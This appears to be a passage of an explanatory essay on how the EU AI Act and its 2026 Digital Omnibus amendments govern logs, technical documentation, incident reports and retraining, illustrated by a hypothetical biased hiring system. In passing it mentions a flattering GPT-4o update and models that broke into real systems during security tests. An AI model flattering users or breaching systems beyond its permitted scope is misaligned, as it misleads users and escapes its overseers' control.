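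The record-keeping duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The main reasons were delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement the regulation's most consequential amendment. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply.

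A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer could therefore use a hiring system released in November 2027 for years without the Act requiring any logs. The exemption also gives the seller a reason to avoid major repairs, since a significant design change would end it.

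### From documentation to incident report

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the rules now in force:

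| Record or step | Who is responsible | Period or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV) | Provider | Complete before release, then kept up to date; available to authorities for 10 years after release |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider builds the logging; provider and deployer each keep the logs they control | At least six months |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider, partly with data from deployers | The system's whole lifetime |
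| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Immediately |
| Report of a serious incident (Article 73) | Provider | As soon as a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 15 days of learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the system's purpose and versions, its design, the origin of its training data, signed and dated test reports, its accuracy for particular groups of people, and the changes made during its life. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, so that deployers can compare them with their own results. The provider must keep the documents available for ten years from release, so this duty could end while the system is still in use.

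Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale and supervise its daily operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article therefore doesn't require a hiring system to log any particular fields, including the model version.

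The retention period for logs must be at least six months and must also suit the system's purpose. Six months would be enough for the hospital group's quarterly reviews, but a bank that learns of a default after a year would need to keep its logs longer.

Monitoring connects the logs to the documentation. The provider must actively collect and analyse performance data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, following a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. The Act originally called for a binding template for this plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance that includes a template. The Commission must adopt this guidance by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need it.

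### A hiring system that wrongly rejects one group

Suppose an employer uses a system that reads job applications and rejects the weakest. According to the instructions for use, it rejects about 8% of qualified applicants, and the rate is similar for all ethnic groups. In April 2028 the employer's recruiters reread a random sample of the first quarter's applications without seeing the system's decisions. They judge 750 applicants to be qualified, 150 of whom belong to one ethnic minority.

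The system had rejected 27 of those 150 (18%) and 48 of the other 600 (8%). The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall rate is 10%, only two points above the declared figure, and the employer might have accepted it if nobody had compared the groups.

The information then passes from the employer to the provider and the authority:

| Date in 2028 | Step | Record used |
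|---|---|---|
| 3 April | The employer finds the gap | Its logs, the recruiters' judgements and applicants' answers to a survey on ethnicity |
| 4 April | The employer stops using the system, and informs the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale | A summary of the finding |
| 5 to 12 April | The provider looks for the cause and warns other customers | Logs from all customers, and the technical documentation |
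| By 19 April | The provider reports a serious incident to the authority | An initial report, which may be incomplete |
| Within 7 days of the report | The authority takes appropriate measures | The report, and any logs and documents it requests |

The employer has to stop using the system because the Act requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must then immediately investigate the causes with the employer.

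Each company starts with only part of the record. If the provider hosts the software, it has the scores and the qualifications that the system extracted from each application, while the employer has the recruiters' judgements and the survey. Of the 150 applicants, 60 listed a vocational diploma introduced in 2027, and the system rejected 20 of them (33%). It rejected 7 of the other 90 (8%). According to the documentation, the training data end in 2026, so they do not include the diploma. This is drift, and retraining on newer applications is a plausible remedy.

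The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as death and serious harm to health, property or the environment. Discrimination in hiring can be such a breach. A provider could argue that a gap in error rates does not prove unlawful discrimination, so the 15-day reporting period has not started. But waiting for certainty would be risky, because the Act requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely. The provider can submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

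The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) provides a draft template for serious incident reports. The purposes of these reports include early warning for authorities and timely corrective measures, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields.

The authority can obtain the logs that the provider controls by making a reasoned request. It can also examine the documentation and the training and test data. It can access the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and the other material has proved insufficient. Since this incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that enforce those rights.

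If the provider had built the hiring system on its own general-purpose model, the report would go instead to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises most such systems and would pass the relevant information to the national authority. If the provider had used another company's model, the report would go to the national authority. If that authority could not obtain the information it needed about the model, it could ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

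### Planned retraining or a substantial modification

A system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The provider can therefore retrain the hiring model without a new assessment if the original documentation described that retraining and the performance expected from it. The US scheme for medical devices uses a similar idea, but the FDA reviews the plan.

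| Change to the hiring system | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new applications by the documented method, with results inside the documented limits | Planned change; no new assessment |
| The same retraining, but errors for another group rise above the documented limit | Outside the plan; a new assessment is likely, and the provider should not release the model in this state |
| Unplanned use of video interviews as an input | New assessment if it affects compliance, which is likely because the data and risks are different |
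| Unplanned use for promotion decisions | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
| Faster software that gives identical results | No new assessment, but the documentation needs an update |

The meaning of "affects" is open to dispute. An unplanned repair that removes discrimination affects compliance by improving it. Requiring a new assessment for every such repair would give providers a reason to delay repairs, but exempting all improvements would let a provider replace most of a model and avoid reassessment by claiming the result is better. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this question.

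A smaller ambiguity concerns retraining. The Act separately confirms that planned changes are not substantial modifications, but that sentence refers to systems that "continue to learn" after release. A model that engineers retrain twice a year may not fit that description. The general definition of a substantial modification should still protect the provider, because it excludes all planned changes.

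For a hiring system, the provider carries out the new assessment itself, so a well-documented repair doesn't have to wait for an outside body's approval. This also makes it easier for a careless provider to approve a bad repair.

If an employer retrains the system on its own applications and the retraining is a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must cooperate by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving technical access for testing.

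### What the Act leaves to standards

The Act leaves it to technical standards to specify which events a hiring system should log, in what format, and how precise the timestamps should be. A provider may meet the Act's requirements in another way, but one that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

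*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two logging standards: ISO/IEC 24970, which provides the international technical specification, and prEN 18229-1, which adapts that specification to the Act. In early June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, and prEN 18229-1 was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as its publication date. That would leave providers of Annex III systems six months to adapt, or less if publication is late.

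CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 circulated by the European standards body CEN, bases the choice of events on risk. The provider decides which events the system should detect, which of them are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

| Source of the trigger | Examples in the draft | Possible use in the hiring system |
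|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes | An application that the system cannot read |
| Automated monitoring | Drift, unwanted bias, inputs outside the intended range | A rising share of unfamiliar diplomas |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions | A recruiter who overturns a rejection |

The technical documentation must justify these choices. It must also explain how accurate the timestamps are, how long the organisation keeps the logs, which privacy limits apply, and how the system reacts if the log runs out of memory. An investigator could then tell whether an entry is missing because nothing happened or because the provider had decided not to record the event.

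CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1, is more closely tied to the Act. It has separate clauses on events that indicate hazards or possible substantial modifications, and on events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. If the hiring system is supposed to receive an updated list of diplomas every month, a missed update could be worth logging.

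The draft also defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was working. The reconstruction must be good enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could hardly verify this without recording the model version, which Article 12 does not mention.

The provider then examines the possible harms, including whether they are irreversible, to decide how much traceability it needs. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. A lost job opportunity may well be irreversible, and an applicant might not suspect discrimination until a year later, in which case keeping the logs for six months would not be enough under the draft.

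Choosing which events to log by risk keeps logs manageable, but providers can only account for risks they have thought of. Anthropic's compiler fault depended on how many requests a server processed together, which few people would have listed as a danger to users. The international draft says that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The European draft addresses this with a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. Reassessment should help with later faults, but it cannot recover details that nobody recorded during the first one.

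### General-purpose models and chatbots

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is not automatically a high-risk system, because its provider offers it for general use. Having millions of users would therefore not have been enough to make the logging and six-month retention rules apply to the flattering GPT-4o update, Claude's faulty servers or Grok's altered prompt.

An employer that sets up a chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in the first table. The chatbot's original provider must normally help the employer, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The employer could then be responsible for technical documentation about a model whose developer has no duty to hand over the information.

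Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and the results of their evaluations, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also supply other information to companies that build on the model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

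Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, document serious incidents and possible corrections, and report both to the AI Office without undue delay. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the reporting template for these incidents is separate from the one for high-risk systems. Neither article sets a minimum retention period for logs of users' conversations.

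The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more specific commitments. Signatories commit to keeping earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after release. For models with systemic risk, they also commit to submitting an initial incident report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and keeping the related records for at least five years. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

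The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this exclusion applies to the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests, because some involved unreleased models that reached real systems.

### Long retention and data protection

One reason to keep logs longer is statistical. Suppose a smaller employer receives 25 qualified applicants a month from the minority in the example. The employer needs data on about 173 of these applicants from before a change and 173 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful rejections from 8% to 18%, at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that much data takes nearly 14 months. If the employer deleted every record after six months, it might never have enough data to confirm the problem.

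Older logs also help people who learn late that a decision was wrong. A rejected applicant cannot easily prove discrimination without the score, the model version and the information the system extracted from the application.

However, a hiring log contains personal data about applicants, most of whom never worked for the company. It may contain their career histories, low scores and, after a bias check, their ethnicity. The longer the company keeps its logs, the more data thieves could steal and the more opportunity the company has to use the data for something else. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not allow organisations to keep identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires. The possibility that a log might someday be useful is a weak reason to keep it, because the same reason would apply to almost any record.

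The Act does not fully settle the conflict. In Osborne Clarke's copy, the six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" EU data-protection law. The minimum gives a company good grounds for keeping logs for six months. To keep them longer, it has to explain why the system's purpose requires it. A provider with a documented reason, such as outcomes that take a long time to appear, is in a much better position than one that simply keeps everything.

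The rules on sensitive data are stricter. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. Nobody else may receive the sensitive data, and providers and deployers must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

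If the employer in the example relies on this article, it cannot simply send its ethnicity survey to the provider. It can calculate the error rates itself and send only the totals. The provider can still find the problem with the diploma, because that comparison does not require anyone's ethnicity. The employer should keep the survey data until it has tested the repaired model on the affected group, since it cannot know before then whether the bias is corrected. An outside auditor who arrived a year later would have to rely on the totals or collect new data.

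Companies can ease much of the conflict by keeping different parts of a log for different periods. The employer could delete the application texts after six months, keep scores and versions under a code for longer, and keep monthly totals for years. The totals would be enough to detect a slow change but not to explain it, a difficulty similar to the one that privacy limits created for Anthropic's engineers. When an incident occurs, the employer can stop the routine deletion of the records concerned. The European Union has also given the AI Office the power to order companies to retain data for the systems it supervises.

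### Quick repair and evidence of the cause

Article 20 requires immediate corrective action, but under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

A provider has good reasons to repair the system at once. If the hiring system assesses 100 qualified applicants from the minority each week across all its customers, an error rate of 18% instead of 8% means that it wrongly rejects ten more of them each week. In medical treatment, a delay could lead to deaths. A provider may also need to change a component to find out whether it caused the fault.

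But a hasty repair can remove the only proof of what went wrong. If the provider retrains the model and overwrites the old one, nobody can rerun the rejected applications under the original conditions. The authority would have to accept the provider's explanation, and the provider has an interest in naming a cause that makes it look less negligent. Other companies could also fail to learn of a fault that their own systems share.

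The provider must inform the authorities before making the alteration, but does not have to wait for their permission. The Act does not specify what a notice under this rule must contain, but a short initial report might be enough, since the Act accepts incomplete ones. Because the rule refers to investigations that alter the system, a provider could argue that a simple rollback is a correction and is therefore not covered. Sending the notice first would still be safer and would take very little time.

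In the example, the employer has already stopped the harm at its own company by suspending the system. The provider can stop it for other customers by disabling automatic rejections and leaving applications to recruiters. It can then copy the model, code, settings and logs to storage that the repair team cannot alter, notify the authority, and begin retraining. An exact copy lets investigators reproduce the failure even after customers have received the new model.

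Saving a copy is harder if the system depends on another company's model. The hiring system's provider may have no access to the weights, and the model's developer may withdraw the version involved before the investigation ends. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could also require notice of model changes and continued access to old versions after an incident.
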